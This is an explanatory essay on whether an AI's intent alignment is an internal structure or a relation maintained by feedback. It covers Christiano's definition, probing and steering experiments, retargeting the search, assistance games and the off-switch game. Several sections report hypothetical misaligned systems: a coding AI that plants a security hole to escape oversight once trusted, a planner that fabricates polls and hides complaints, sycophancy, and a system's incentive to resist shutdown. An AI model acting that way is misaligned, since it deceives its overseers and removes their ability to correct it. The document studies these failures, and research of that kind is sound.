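# Whether intent alignment can be specified inside a model or only approached through feedback

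## What intent alignment means and what is in dispute

An AI system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what a particular person or group wants it to do. Alignment researchers call that person or group the principal, a term borrowed from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. Much of their work concerns how to build intent-aligned systems and how to check for alignment, but they also disagree about the more basic question of what kind of property intent alignment is. On one view, it is a fact about the system that a good enough description of its machinery could specify. On another, it is a relation between the system and a human mind that changes from day to day and that the system cannot inspect, so only continual feedback (ratings, corrections, answers to questions, approval, an order to shut down) can keep the system aligned with what the person wants.

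The word "alignment" is broader than "intent alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who uses the word must specify what is aligned and with what. They find three answers in current use. Some researchers mean that a system's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions, so that a model which follows instructions better is more aligned. Others mean that deployed systems, together with the social settings around them, do not make bad trends in society worse. The third meaning comes from people worried that very capable future systems might steer the world towards ends nobody wanted, among whom the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016. Intent alignment combines parts of the first and third meanings, because it compares what a system is aiming at with what somebody wants.

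### "A is trying to do what H wants it to do"

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with its human operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." By 2021, when Christiano spoke to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same thing.

His model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. None of this counts against alignment, because Christiano means the word as a statement about the assistant's motives and leaves knowledge and ability out. Teaching the assistant more about H would make for a better assistant and not for a more aligned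 one. (There is a floor. If a system cannot recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned.)

Christiano's definition of intent alignment is narrower than some common uses of "aligned". Jha and colleagues describe a meaning under which any output that falls short of the most competent possible one is misaligned to some degree. If a chatbot invents a court case while helping with a legal brief, that is an alignment failure in this broader sense. Under Christiano's definition, the invention doesn't show whether the chatbot is aligned, since a system might produce it while doing its best to help. Christiano told Filan that he worried about a future in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and work at cross purposes to the people they nominally serve. He compared it to a world with ten bad employees for every human being.

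Under Christiano's definition, A can be aligned with H even when it is wrong about what H wants. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. Read de re ("about the thing"), the claim is about the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so it is false because A is not trying to get oranges. Read de dicto ("about what is said"), the claim is true because A does aim to do what H wants and is only mistaken in thinking that buying apples would achieve this. Christiano intends the de dicto reading.

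The definition also covers asking questions. An aligned A would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the question would be, and A could get that wrong too. So the definition already includes feedback as something an aligned system seeks because of what it is trying to do. The dispute is over whether feedback has any larger role.

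Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" and traces the problem to two of its phrases, one of which is "trying". He thinks it would be a mistake, though a convenient one, to say that a trained system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it does not follow that people are motivated to maximise their fitness.

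Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, gives "trying" a reading from the outside. Imagine an observer with unlimited data about a system's behaviour and a perfect method for inferring an objective from it. The system is intent-aligned, for Hubinger, if flawless pursuit of that inferred objective would involve no action that people judge bad or dangerous. He keeps a separate term, inner alignment, for systems that carry an objective inside them and search for ways to achieve it, and he points out that a system with no such internal objective can still be intent-aligned. It seems to follow that two systems which would behave alike in every situation get the same verdict whatever goes on inside them. Someone who takes Christiano's talk of motives literally might want to look inside before agreeing. (A reviewer of Hubinger's post also complained that it is far from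 clear what the perfect method of inference would be.)

Christiano thinks the other troublesome phrase, "what H wants", is worse. Suppose a system infers H's wishes from H's behaviour using a badly wrong theory of how people behave, and ends up pursuing something H would find bizarre. One could say that it is still trying to do what H wants but is badly mistaken, or that "what H wants" has become the system's label for something unrelated to H. The definition leaves open when an error about H becomes a different aim. It also presupposes that H wants something definite, which critics who call intent alignment incoherent deny.

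### Intent and values

People often confuse intent alignment with value alignment. A value-aligned system would share a person's values, or humanity's, closely enough to act on them without further instruction. Christiano used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human values before he settled on the narrower definition. Seth Herd, who has written about AI systems that follow instructions, describes intent alignment in a reply to the LessWrong post *Intent alignment seems incoherent* as a personal and short-term target, roughly following instructions as the person intended them.

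Suppose a woman asks an AI system to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, which leaves at five in the morning. She also cares about her sleep and about her brother in Porto, whom she has not spoken to for a year. A system aligned with her intent books the flight, perhaps after checking that she has noticed the departure time. A system that shared her values and acted on them unprompted might book a later flight or write to her brother. She may well value a reconciliation but not want a machine to arrange it.

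The choice of target affects where it is plausible to look for alignment. Values generally change slowly, so a system could perhaps contain a usable copy of them. But training that finished last year cannot have taught the system what somebody wants done this afternoon, so it has to learn that from what the person says and does now. The distinction between values and intentions is not sharp, because Christiano's definition covers whatever H wants, and H might want a system to work out her deeper values and act on those.

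### The parts of a model

Researchers have mostly tried to find any of this in language models. A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The weights are the numbers in the calculation that training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged. Even a small current model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input text. Each layer of the model computes a new list of these numbers from the list before it. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

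Developers first adjust a model's weights so that it predicts enormous amounts of text. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably act as an assistant. They then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and usually on human feedback. In the standard method, people compare replies and mark the better one, developers train a second model to predict these choices, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to make it more likely to give replies that the second scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the well-known example, and Jha and colleagues quote its developers' complaint that untuned models "are not aligned with their users".

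Feedback can reach a model in two ways. Ratings during training change its weights. A correction during a conversation, such as "no, shorter", changes only its activations, and the effect ends with the conversation unless some form of memory carries the correction over.

Researchers study a model's internals with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information, such as the language of a message, from the model's activations alone. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained probes to predict what a person wanted from a reply. In each test message, someone shared a thing they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or a blunt evaluation. The messages came in pairs that ended in identical words, and only an earlier clause revealed the wish. Kwon recorded the activations just before the model would begin to answer,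 trained the probe on seven of eight ways of phrasing the two wishes, and tested it on the eighth. At layer 24 of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe was right every time, while a classifier that saw only which words occurred did no better than chance. On the base version of the model, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time, so the distinction was present in the activations before any instruction tuning.

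The model's replies reflected what the sender wanted less reliably than its activations did. When the sender wanted recognition, the model gave it without criticism only about 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise offered unsolicited feedback.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The experimenter chooses a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers, and adds it to the activations at some layer while the model writes. When Kwon did this at layer 30, the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition rose to 98 per cent. The obvious direction, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of message at the layer where the probe worked best, had not moved the behaviour the right way. Kwon found one that did only after changing both the layer and the method of computing the direction. At the strength that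 worked best, steering could also override an explicit request.

This is one narrow contrast in a handful of fairly small models, and three of the six in the main comparison mostly respected the wish without any steering. Still, it shows that information about a person's wish can be present in the activations without controlling the reply, a distinction that "the model understands what I want" tends to blur. A push towards acknowledgement that persists when the person has asked for something else is also a poor candidate for trying to do what that person wants, even if it scores well on people who wanted acknowledgement.

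### Three questions

What alignment is, how to produce it, and how to verify it are separate questions. Answering one does not settle the others, although people often argue as if it did.

Suppose that months of training on human ratings give a model weights that make it try to do what its principal wants, and that it keeps trying after the developers stop collecting ratings. Feedback produced the alignment, but the alignment consists in the resulting weights, just as a person's ability to swim is distinct from the lessons that taught her. So developers' reliance on feedback does not show that alignment is a feedback relation. The example does not show the opposite either, because the same weights might stop producing alignment once the principal's wishes changed.

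Whether a system is aligned can also be a separate question from whether anyone can verify that it is. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes a system with a perfectly specified objective whose outputs nobody can effectively monitor. LaCroix considers this system not aligned, because LaCroix treats alignment as a judgement about the whole arrangement of people and machines, including who knows what. The same system might well be aligned under Christiano's definition, although its principal would be unable to tell.

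Kwon's experiment illustrates the difference between producing alignment and verifying it. The experiment changed the model's behaviour from inside by editing its activations. Three people then checked the change from outside by reading a sample of replies, without knowing which came from the steered model, and marking those that offered unsolicited feedback. By majority vote, the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition rose from 71 per cent to 100 per cent. This result is consistent with either view of what alignment is.

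The fact that "aligned with" is a relational expression doesn't settle the question either. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but as long as the lock stays the same, a locksmith can make a key that fits from a drawing of the key alone. The disagreement is over whether anything comparable holds for a model and a person, and there are three main positions.

- Alignment is a structure inside the model: some arrangement of weights and activations amounts to trying to do what the principal wants, and whoever could specify that arrangement would have specified alignment.
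- Alignment is a relation between the model and the principal's latent state, the part of her mind that fixes what she wants and that the system cannot observe directly, and it lasts only while feedback keeps the model in touch with that state.
- Alignment needs a pointer, an internal state that refers to "whatever the principal wants" without spelling it out, as on the de dicto reading of the apple example, while the principal's own mind fixes what the pointer refers to.

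## The view that alignment is a structure inside the model

The case for locating alignment inside a model starts from the idea that motives cause behaviour. Different motives can produce the same behaviour for a long time, then different behaviour when circumstances change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a hypothetical system that writes code. Human programmers review its work, and the developers reward it according to how many of its changes go into the live product. This training could produce a system that aims to write good code or one that aims to get its changes deployed. While reviewers are watching closely, either goal will mostly lead to code that passes review. In the example, the system has learned to aim at deployment. Once the developers trust it enough to give it more permissions and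 less oversight, it deploys a change containing a security hole that later lets it deploy code without any oversight.

A second system might aim at good code and pass all the same reviews. Both systems have the same developers, who want the same thing from each, but only the first will open the security hole. A network's output depends on its weights and its input (and on some randomness, if it picks words by chance). So if the two systems act differently when given the same permissions, the difference must be in their weights. Explaining what makes one aligned and the other misaligned would require describing that difference. This is compatible with Hubinger's reading of "trying" from the outside, because his imaginary observer sees the system's behaviour in every situation, while real developers see only the situations they have tested.

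In this argument, the whole difference can lie inside the systems because the developers' wishes are held constant. If two developers wanted opposite things, the same system could be aligned with one and misaligned with the other. A defender of this view therefore has to either say that a structure amounts to alignment with a particular principal whose wishes do not change, or describe a structure that would amount to alignment whatever the principal wanted.

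### Intrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues define misalignment in a way that mostly follows this reasoning. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not approve of. Intrinsic reasons are factors that the system could in principle predict, which must therefore be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The system "knows" these reasons in a generous sense, since it doesn't have to be able to put them into words. A factor counts if a probe could predict it from a language model's activations. Rules of thumb that training has built in also count, and the report compares these to a person's unconscious biases.

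Their contrasting example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral without the system knowing it. The harm depends on a fact about the user's surroundings that the system couldn't access, so the reason is extrinsic, and the report classes the joke as a mistake rather than misalignment. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the system had told the same joke anyway, the reason could well have been intrinsic. Christiano's definition, which leaves knowledge out, leads to a similar conclusion about the original case.

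The report divides intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as a badly chosen reward, and flawed cognition, such as a false belief or an unwanted goal. Both may contribute when a model tells users what they want to hear. For example, raters may have preferred replies that matched their own views, and the trained model may contain a part that infers the user's opinion of an argument and changes the model's evaluation to match it.

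Shah and colleagues conclude that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself. For any given input, they write, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, whereas assessing misuse or mistakes also requires looking at how people are using the system. Their definition doesn't quite support this. The finished model doesn't include the training process, and someone who has only the weights might be unable to work out what the developers rewarded. Whether the designers would endorse a reason is also a fact about the designers. The report's own test for ruling out misalignment relies on human judgment too. Overseers would have to know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and be right whenever they endorsed one. Better tools for looking inside models could help overseers learn what the system knew, but the overseers would still have to decide whether to endorse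 the output. The report adds that nobody yet knows whether this kind of oversight will be effective in practice.

The definition also makes the developers the principal. A chatbot that knowingly worked against its users with its developers' approval would not be misaligned in this sense, even though it would not be trying to do what its users want.

### Retargeting the search

If alignment is a structure inside the model, someone with good enough tools might be able to build it directly. The best-known proposal of this kind is "Just Retarget the Search", from John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth had noticed that researchers would describe a complicated training scheme and then add that it would work better with better interpretability tools, which are tools for working out what the computations inside a network do. He asks why anyone who had such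 tools would still need the training scheme.

The proposal assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the model. "Search" here means any process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it, not necessarily by listing and comparing every possible plan. Wentworth expects this partly because plans break down into smaller plans. Someone travelling from Leeds to Naples has to get to an airport, which is another planning problem of the same kind. A network that reuses one procedure for the whole journey and each leg needs less machinery than one with a separate procedure for each, and Wentworth thinks training favours compact solutions. A reusable procedure has to accept different goals as inputs, which would let an engineer supply her own.

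The other assumption is that the model will have a usable internal concept of whatever the engineer wants it to aim at. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). The engineer finds the concept and the search process inside the model, then rewires the search process or sets its input so that the concept becomes the goal of the search.

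Each step is harder than it sounds. Finding the concept would probably be more like writing a description in the model's internal language than picking an item from a list. The engineer would probably also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, starting when the search process was only partly formed, because otherwise a misaligned system might emerge first. Wentworth regards these as details that researchers could work out.

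Another hypothetical case in the Google DeepMind report shows what the rewiring is supposed to achieve. An AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows most people would dislike the plan, but it believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. The system has a fairly accurate idea of what people want, but its planning aims at something else. Under Wentworth's proposal, the system would be aligned if its planning were connected to that idea. The gap Kwon found between a small model's activations and its replies is a much milder case of the same missing connection.

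Wentworth claims that the method would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that the goal inside the system is the one its designers chose. The designers would still have to choose the right goal, which researchers call the outer alignment problem. He thinks the proposal is a useful baseline because it removes one hard part of alignment, while other schemes tend to move that part somewhere less visible. But he would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because an error in choosing the goal could be fatal, and he would prefer a goal that would not lead to disaster if it were slightly wrong.

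### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's reason for expecting the model to have the right concept is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Roughly, this is the idea that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any mind that has to deal with it, so people and AI systems will tend to arrive at the same ones.

The essay *Alignment By Default* illustrates the problem with a forest. A low-level physical model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but someone could use it to predict the forest perfectly without knowing which parts of the model were trees. The hypothesis gives a reason to think that a learning system would identify the trees anyway. Things that are far apart mostly affect each other through a small amount of information, and noise wipes out the rest. A tree's position and height affect the birds, the path walkers take around it, and the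 light in a nearby house, while the exact arrangement of molecules in its bark affects almost nothing at a distance. A system with limited capacity therefore does well to track the position and height and ignore the molecules. People do the same, which is how they arrive at the concept of a tree.

If the hypothesis is true of the concepts that matter for alignment, the engineer's job becomes much easier. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that, given powerful interpretability tools, a target is easier to describe to an AI system the closer the system's internal representations are to human concepts, and that this could greatly reduce the data needed to align it.

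Trees are an easy case, though. People from different cultures agree about trees much more than about values, and a learner that has never encountered snow has no reason to form a concept of it. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values", which favours intent alignment over value alignment as a target. For language models, the general hypothesis may not be necessary. People constantly write about what other people want, and a model that predicts their writing has to keep track of it, whether or not every possible mind would do the same. But a concept learned from how people ordinarily talk about wanting may not be safe to give a powerful planner as its goal.

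### Whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind report, agreed in a comment on Wentworth's post that the proposal was an interesting baseline, but he doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He thought the assumption was a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Because little is known about that, he gave the claim a low probability to begin with, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak.

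He was also worried about efficiency. A network that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It could perhaps compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work lies in coming up with those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may not achieve much. (If you ask a pastry chef for ten ideas and pick the one with the most protein, you will still get a dessert.)

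Wentworth replied that search does not have to mean guessing and checking. Efficient search methods use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. One general way to generate them is to solve an easier version of the problem first. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line helps you choose which corridors to try when you put the walls back. This heuristic works wherever the exit is. Wentworth thinks many heuristics depend a lot on the environment and little on the goal, so they would still be useful if the goal changed.

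Rohin Shah then distinguished two kinds of system. In one, the whole system is a single search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine, and another part of the system decides what to search for. Wentworth had roughly the second kind in mind. Such a system would run the search repeatedly on small problems, such as how to get to the airport. Wentworth would leave those alone and change only what he calls the "outermost call", the overall goal that the small problems serve. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and had no very strong reason to expect retargeting to fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search, and he wasn't sure where the concepts would be in such a system.

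Rohin Shah also asked whether someone who fully understood an adult human's brain and could edit it would be able to retarget that person's search. He expected not, while Wentworth expected that it would basically work, although the result would be very different from a human being. Wentworth's evidence was a colleague who had, over a couple of years, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates, and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. This is good evidence that a person can work towards a wide range of goals, but weaker evidence that editing a brain could retarget its search, because people asked the colleague to do these jobs and he presumably had his own reasons for agreeing. Wentworth himself thinks that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and rarely use whatever general search process they have.

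Mark Xu illustrated the point about heuristics with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish plays so well because it combines a search through possible moves with very specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. If somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but the specialised judgements would no longer help and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Xu expected something similar if an AI system that had a concept of human values were rewired to pursue them. The system would still have to learn to predict the long-run effects of its actions on human values, and until then it would be less capable than systems pursuing the goals that had shaped their heuristics.

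Wentworth seems to have accepted much of this but replied that highly specialised systems will not be generally intelligent, and that most of the danger comes from systems that are. Xu answered that general intelligence can be very uneven. For example, people are general reasoners but are much better at pursuing social status than at building large cubes of iron. Another commenter thought that retargeted systems might pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough, if competition from other systems was not too fierce.

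Xu's objection is about how capable a retargeted system would be, which doesn't affect whether it is aligned in Christiano's sense. Shah's doubt is more relevant to what alignment could be. If a model has no separable search process, the engineer has nothing to connect the concept to, and "what the model is trying to do" might describe thousands of small dispositions spread across the weights. The two code-writing systems would still differ internally, but the shortest accurate description of that difference might be too long for anyone to use.

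Rohin Shah also pointed out that Wentworth's retargeting proposal needs very good interpretability tools, whereas some rival schemes could use poor ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Shah imagined one system using a crude reading of the other's activations to show that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting cannot use such a partial reading.

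A commenter suggested a more modest version that needs less from the search process. If researchers could detect a search process and read its goal, they could restart training with different settings whenever the goal was wrong, and perhaps stop each attempt early, once the goal was stable. They would use the internal structure only to verify alignment, which ordinary training would still have to produce. This would avoid Xu's problem because the heuristics would develop along with the goal.

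### Planning in game-playing networks

In November 2022, a few months after Wentworth's post, *Searching for Search* said that researchers had no clear account of what "search" is and very little idea which algorithms neural networks were likely to learn. Since then, researchers have looked for planning inside networks that play simple games.

An early result came from a network that guides a mouse through a maze to cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post from March 2023, reported that some of the network's activations tracked the position of the cheese, and that changing them could partly redirect the mouse. This is a small case of retargeting, though the goal was only a location.

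Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thinking ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network is model-free, which means that, unlike systems such as MuZero, it has no explicit model of the game for predicting the consequences of a move. It already behaved as if it were planning, but a large set of good habits might produce the same behavior.

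Bush and colleagues looked in the network's activations for concepts that would be useful for planning. They present three kinds of evidence that the network has learned such concepts and uses them. They conclude that it forms plans internally, and they could steer it by altering those plans. They describe this as the first evidence from inside a network, rather than from its behaviour, that model-free systems can learn to plan.

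The result counts against the strongest form of the doubt about search, since training produced planning that nobody had built in. It gives less support to the idea that an engineer could retarget that planning, because changing a plan is not the same as changing the goal that plans serve. A test of Wentworth's proposal would have to give the network a new goal and see whether it made good plans for that goal. Xu's example suggests that it might plan badly, because training only on Sokoban does not reward learning heuristics for anything else. Language models train on a far wider range of problems, which on Wentworth's argument should make general-purpose search more likely, so results from the Sokoban network may not apply to them, whether they favor his proposal or not.

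### Whether the target would hold up

Even if a model had a retargetable search and a concept of what the user intends, the concept might be too vague to serve as a goal. Training makes a network's representations only as precise as its task requires. A language model may never have had to separate what a user wants now, what she would want after seeing the results, and what a persuasive assistant could get her to want, because in most of its training text these distinctions matter little for predicting the next word. The vagueness would be harmless when she was booking a flight, but it would matter a great deal when a planner was considering thousands of ways to satisfy her, including some that worked by changing her mind.

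The rewiring would not make the concept more precise, because it only changes what the search aims at. Wentworth recognizes part of this difficulty when he says that the system would need to be competent enough to cope with changes in its understanding of the world, since otherwise the target might fall apart. Repeating the rewiring during training might help, because the engineer could update the connection as the model's concepts improved. But at each stage she would need an independent way to tell which version of the concept was right.

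Another commenter likes the proposal and thinks it would also work for systems whose programmers had built the search process by hand, but lists several open problems. The system will encounter cases its concepts don't clearly cover, both as it learns new things and when it considers innovative plans that would make the world unlike anything it has seen. Early in training, the system also has not yet learned the concept it is supposed to pursue.

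The same commenter thinks that a system's own intentions may be especially hard to read. Researchers can look for a model's concept of a dog by showing it pictures of dogs and seeing which activations respond. They can look for its concept of deception by giving it stories in which one person deceives another. But these stories are not examples of the model intending to deceive, and researchers have no simple way to collect labelled examples of the model's own intentions. A probe trained on the stories might respond whenever the model was thinking about deception, including when it was warning a user about a scam. The intentions could still exist inside the model, but the difficulty of verifying them is a problem for Wentworth's method, because the engineer has to know the search's current target to be confident that she has changed it.

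Even if a rewiring successfully set the model's goal to "what the user intends", the model would still have to learn the details from the user. Its weights would not contain the fact that a particular woman wanted to fly to Lisbon this afternoon, for example, though a competent search would presumably arrive at the plan of asking her. Some of Wentworth's other targets, such as human values, would put more of the detail into the model itself, where it could go out of date.

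## The view that alignment is a relation kept up by feedback

The example of the two code-writing systems held the developers' wishes fixed and varied the systems' internals. The case for treating alignment as a relation does the reverse. Suppose two women send identical messages to identical copies of an AI system, asking it to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. One knows the flight leaves at five in the morning and wants it anyway. The other hasn't noticed the time and would be furious. The copies have the same weights and the same input, so they do the same thing, leaving aside any randomness. If they book the flight, the second woman does not get what she wants. Nobody could discover this by examining the copies, because the two cases differ only in what the women know and want.

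A change of mind has the same effect as a change of person. If the first woman's meeting moves to Porto overnight, her wishes change while the system's weights stay the same. So on this view, no fixed content inside a model could keep matching what a person wants, because some of it is hidden from the system and some of it will change. The system can keep up only if it keeps receiving information about the person.

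Someone who accepts Christiano's definition could answer that both copies were trying to do what the women wanted, and one guessed wrong. That is a good answer for a single booking, but a weaker one over repeated bookings. If the second woman writes back "never that early" and the system books the same flight in each of the next two months, it is hard to maintain that it is trying to do what she wants. Trying to do what somebody wants over several months seems to include taking notice when she says it is going wrong. A defender of the relational view can therefore keep Christiano's definition and claim that responding to corrections is part of satisfying it.

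### Principals and agents

Alignment researchers took the word "principal" from economic models in which an employee has desires of his own and knows things his employer doesn't. The employer tries to design incentives that bring their interests together. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine, unlike an employee, has no desires apart from those its builders give it, so misalignment arises entirely from a gap in information. If the builders could write down exactly what people wanted, they could program it in.

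LaCroix develops the economic comparison into a relational account of alignment, in which misalignment can lie in a system's objectives, in differences between what the parties know, or in whose interests the system serves. For example, a predictive policing system trained on biased arrest records may suit the police department that bought it but fail the residents of the neighbourhoods where it sends officers, who have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is something institutions have to manage continually, not a technical property of a model. On this account, institutions have to decide what counts as aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

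This goes well beyond intent alignment, since most of those residents never gave the system an instruction. But "for whom" still matters for intent alignment because, as with the two developers who wanted opposite things, a verdict that doesn't name the principal is incomplete. That alone doesn't make feedback essential, as the key and lock example showed. To show that alignment lasts only while feedback continues, the relational view must explain what feedback does.

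### Assistance games

The best-developed account is the mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and most researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The game consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
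- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ, of which the human observes the true one and the robot does not;
- a reward function, which takes the state, both actions and θ and gives both players the same number;
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know and which supplies the robot's prior, its belief before it has seen anything;
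- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, the players see the state, choose their actions, collect the reward and see each other's actions. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

In this model, θ represents the principal's latent state. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

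The robot learns by Bayes' rule. If the human takes action *a* in state *s*, then for every possible θ,

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with that θ would do *a* in *s*.

The robot then rescales its beliefs so that they add up to one. The last factor is a model of how people behave, and if it is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs only its current belief about θ from the past. They can therefore convert the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard single-player problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. POMDPs are still very hard to solve.

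Feedback in an assistance game includes far more than ratings, because anything the human does is evidence about θ. If she knows the robot is watching, she may do better by acting differently from how she would act alone. In one example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.52 and a paperclip at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that did not know her preferences beforehand and assumed she was working alone would conclude that she mostly cared about staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes and gains 3.2 on those the robot makes.

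The basic game has only one human, and its θ is static, so it doesn't cover a person who changes her mind halfway through. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people with different payoffs. Each person may have a reason to mislead the robot, much as a voter may have a reason to vote tactically, but misleading it by choosing something they don't like lowers that person's own payoff.

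### A game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals

For years researchers could solve only toy assistance games, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. Only the human player can see the plan of the house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, though few are legal at any moment. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and an incorrect placement or removal loses one.

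The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used training method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the unseen house were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several PPO variants contributed about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A single network takes in the game's history and outputs promising actions, an estimate of future reward, and predictions of which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these outputs to simulate the consequences of different actions. In tests with a simulated human partner and houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the partner's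 actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated partner had to behave like a person for this to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and tried eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built houses far faster than the people did, while those that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. Training with partners that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. When real people built a house with several assistants in turn, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant fine-tuned on examples of expert help and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it had made the walls too tall, and when the player broke a single block, it broke the others at that height.

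So a system can track a hidden goal through somebody's ordinary actions in a game far too large to solve exactly. But the trainers had an advantage that nobody has with a living person's wishes, which is that they had the goals on file. A program could check every block against the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with written descriptions of tasks as the goals, one model playing the user, and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. They expect this to reward clarifying questions and to give less reward for fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. The written description would still have to be an adequate stand-in for what a person wants. (They did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human ratings, which is hard to apply to a game where most moves are just walking.)

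### The off switch

Shutting a system down is the most drastic feedback a principal can give. A system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the human's wishes would remove that reason. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

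Suppose a machine is considering deleting ten years of a woman's old email. Deletion is worth +10 to her if she wants the space and −20 if she wants to keep the archive. The machine assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to these two cases. Deleting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first and she always answers correctly, it deletes the email only when she wants the space, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

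Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When the human is rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even if the robot is 99% sure that she wants the space, asking is worth 9.9, compared with 9.7 for deleting at once.

But people make mistakes, so suppose she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. The machine then deletes in 90 per cent of the cases where it should, which adds 6.3 to the expected value of asking, and in 10 per cent of the cases where it shouldn't, which subtracts 0.6. Asking is now worth 5.7, still much better than deleting at once. But if the probability that deleting is right rises to 0.99, deleting at once is better than asking.

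| Probability that she wants the email deleted | Delete at once | Do nothing | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

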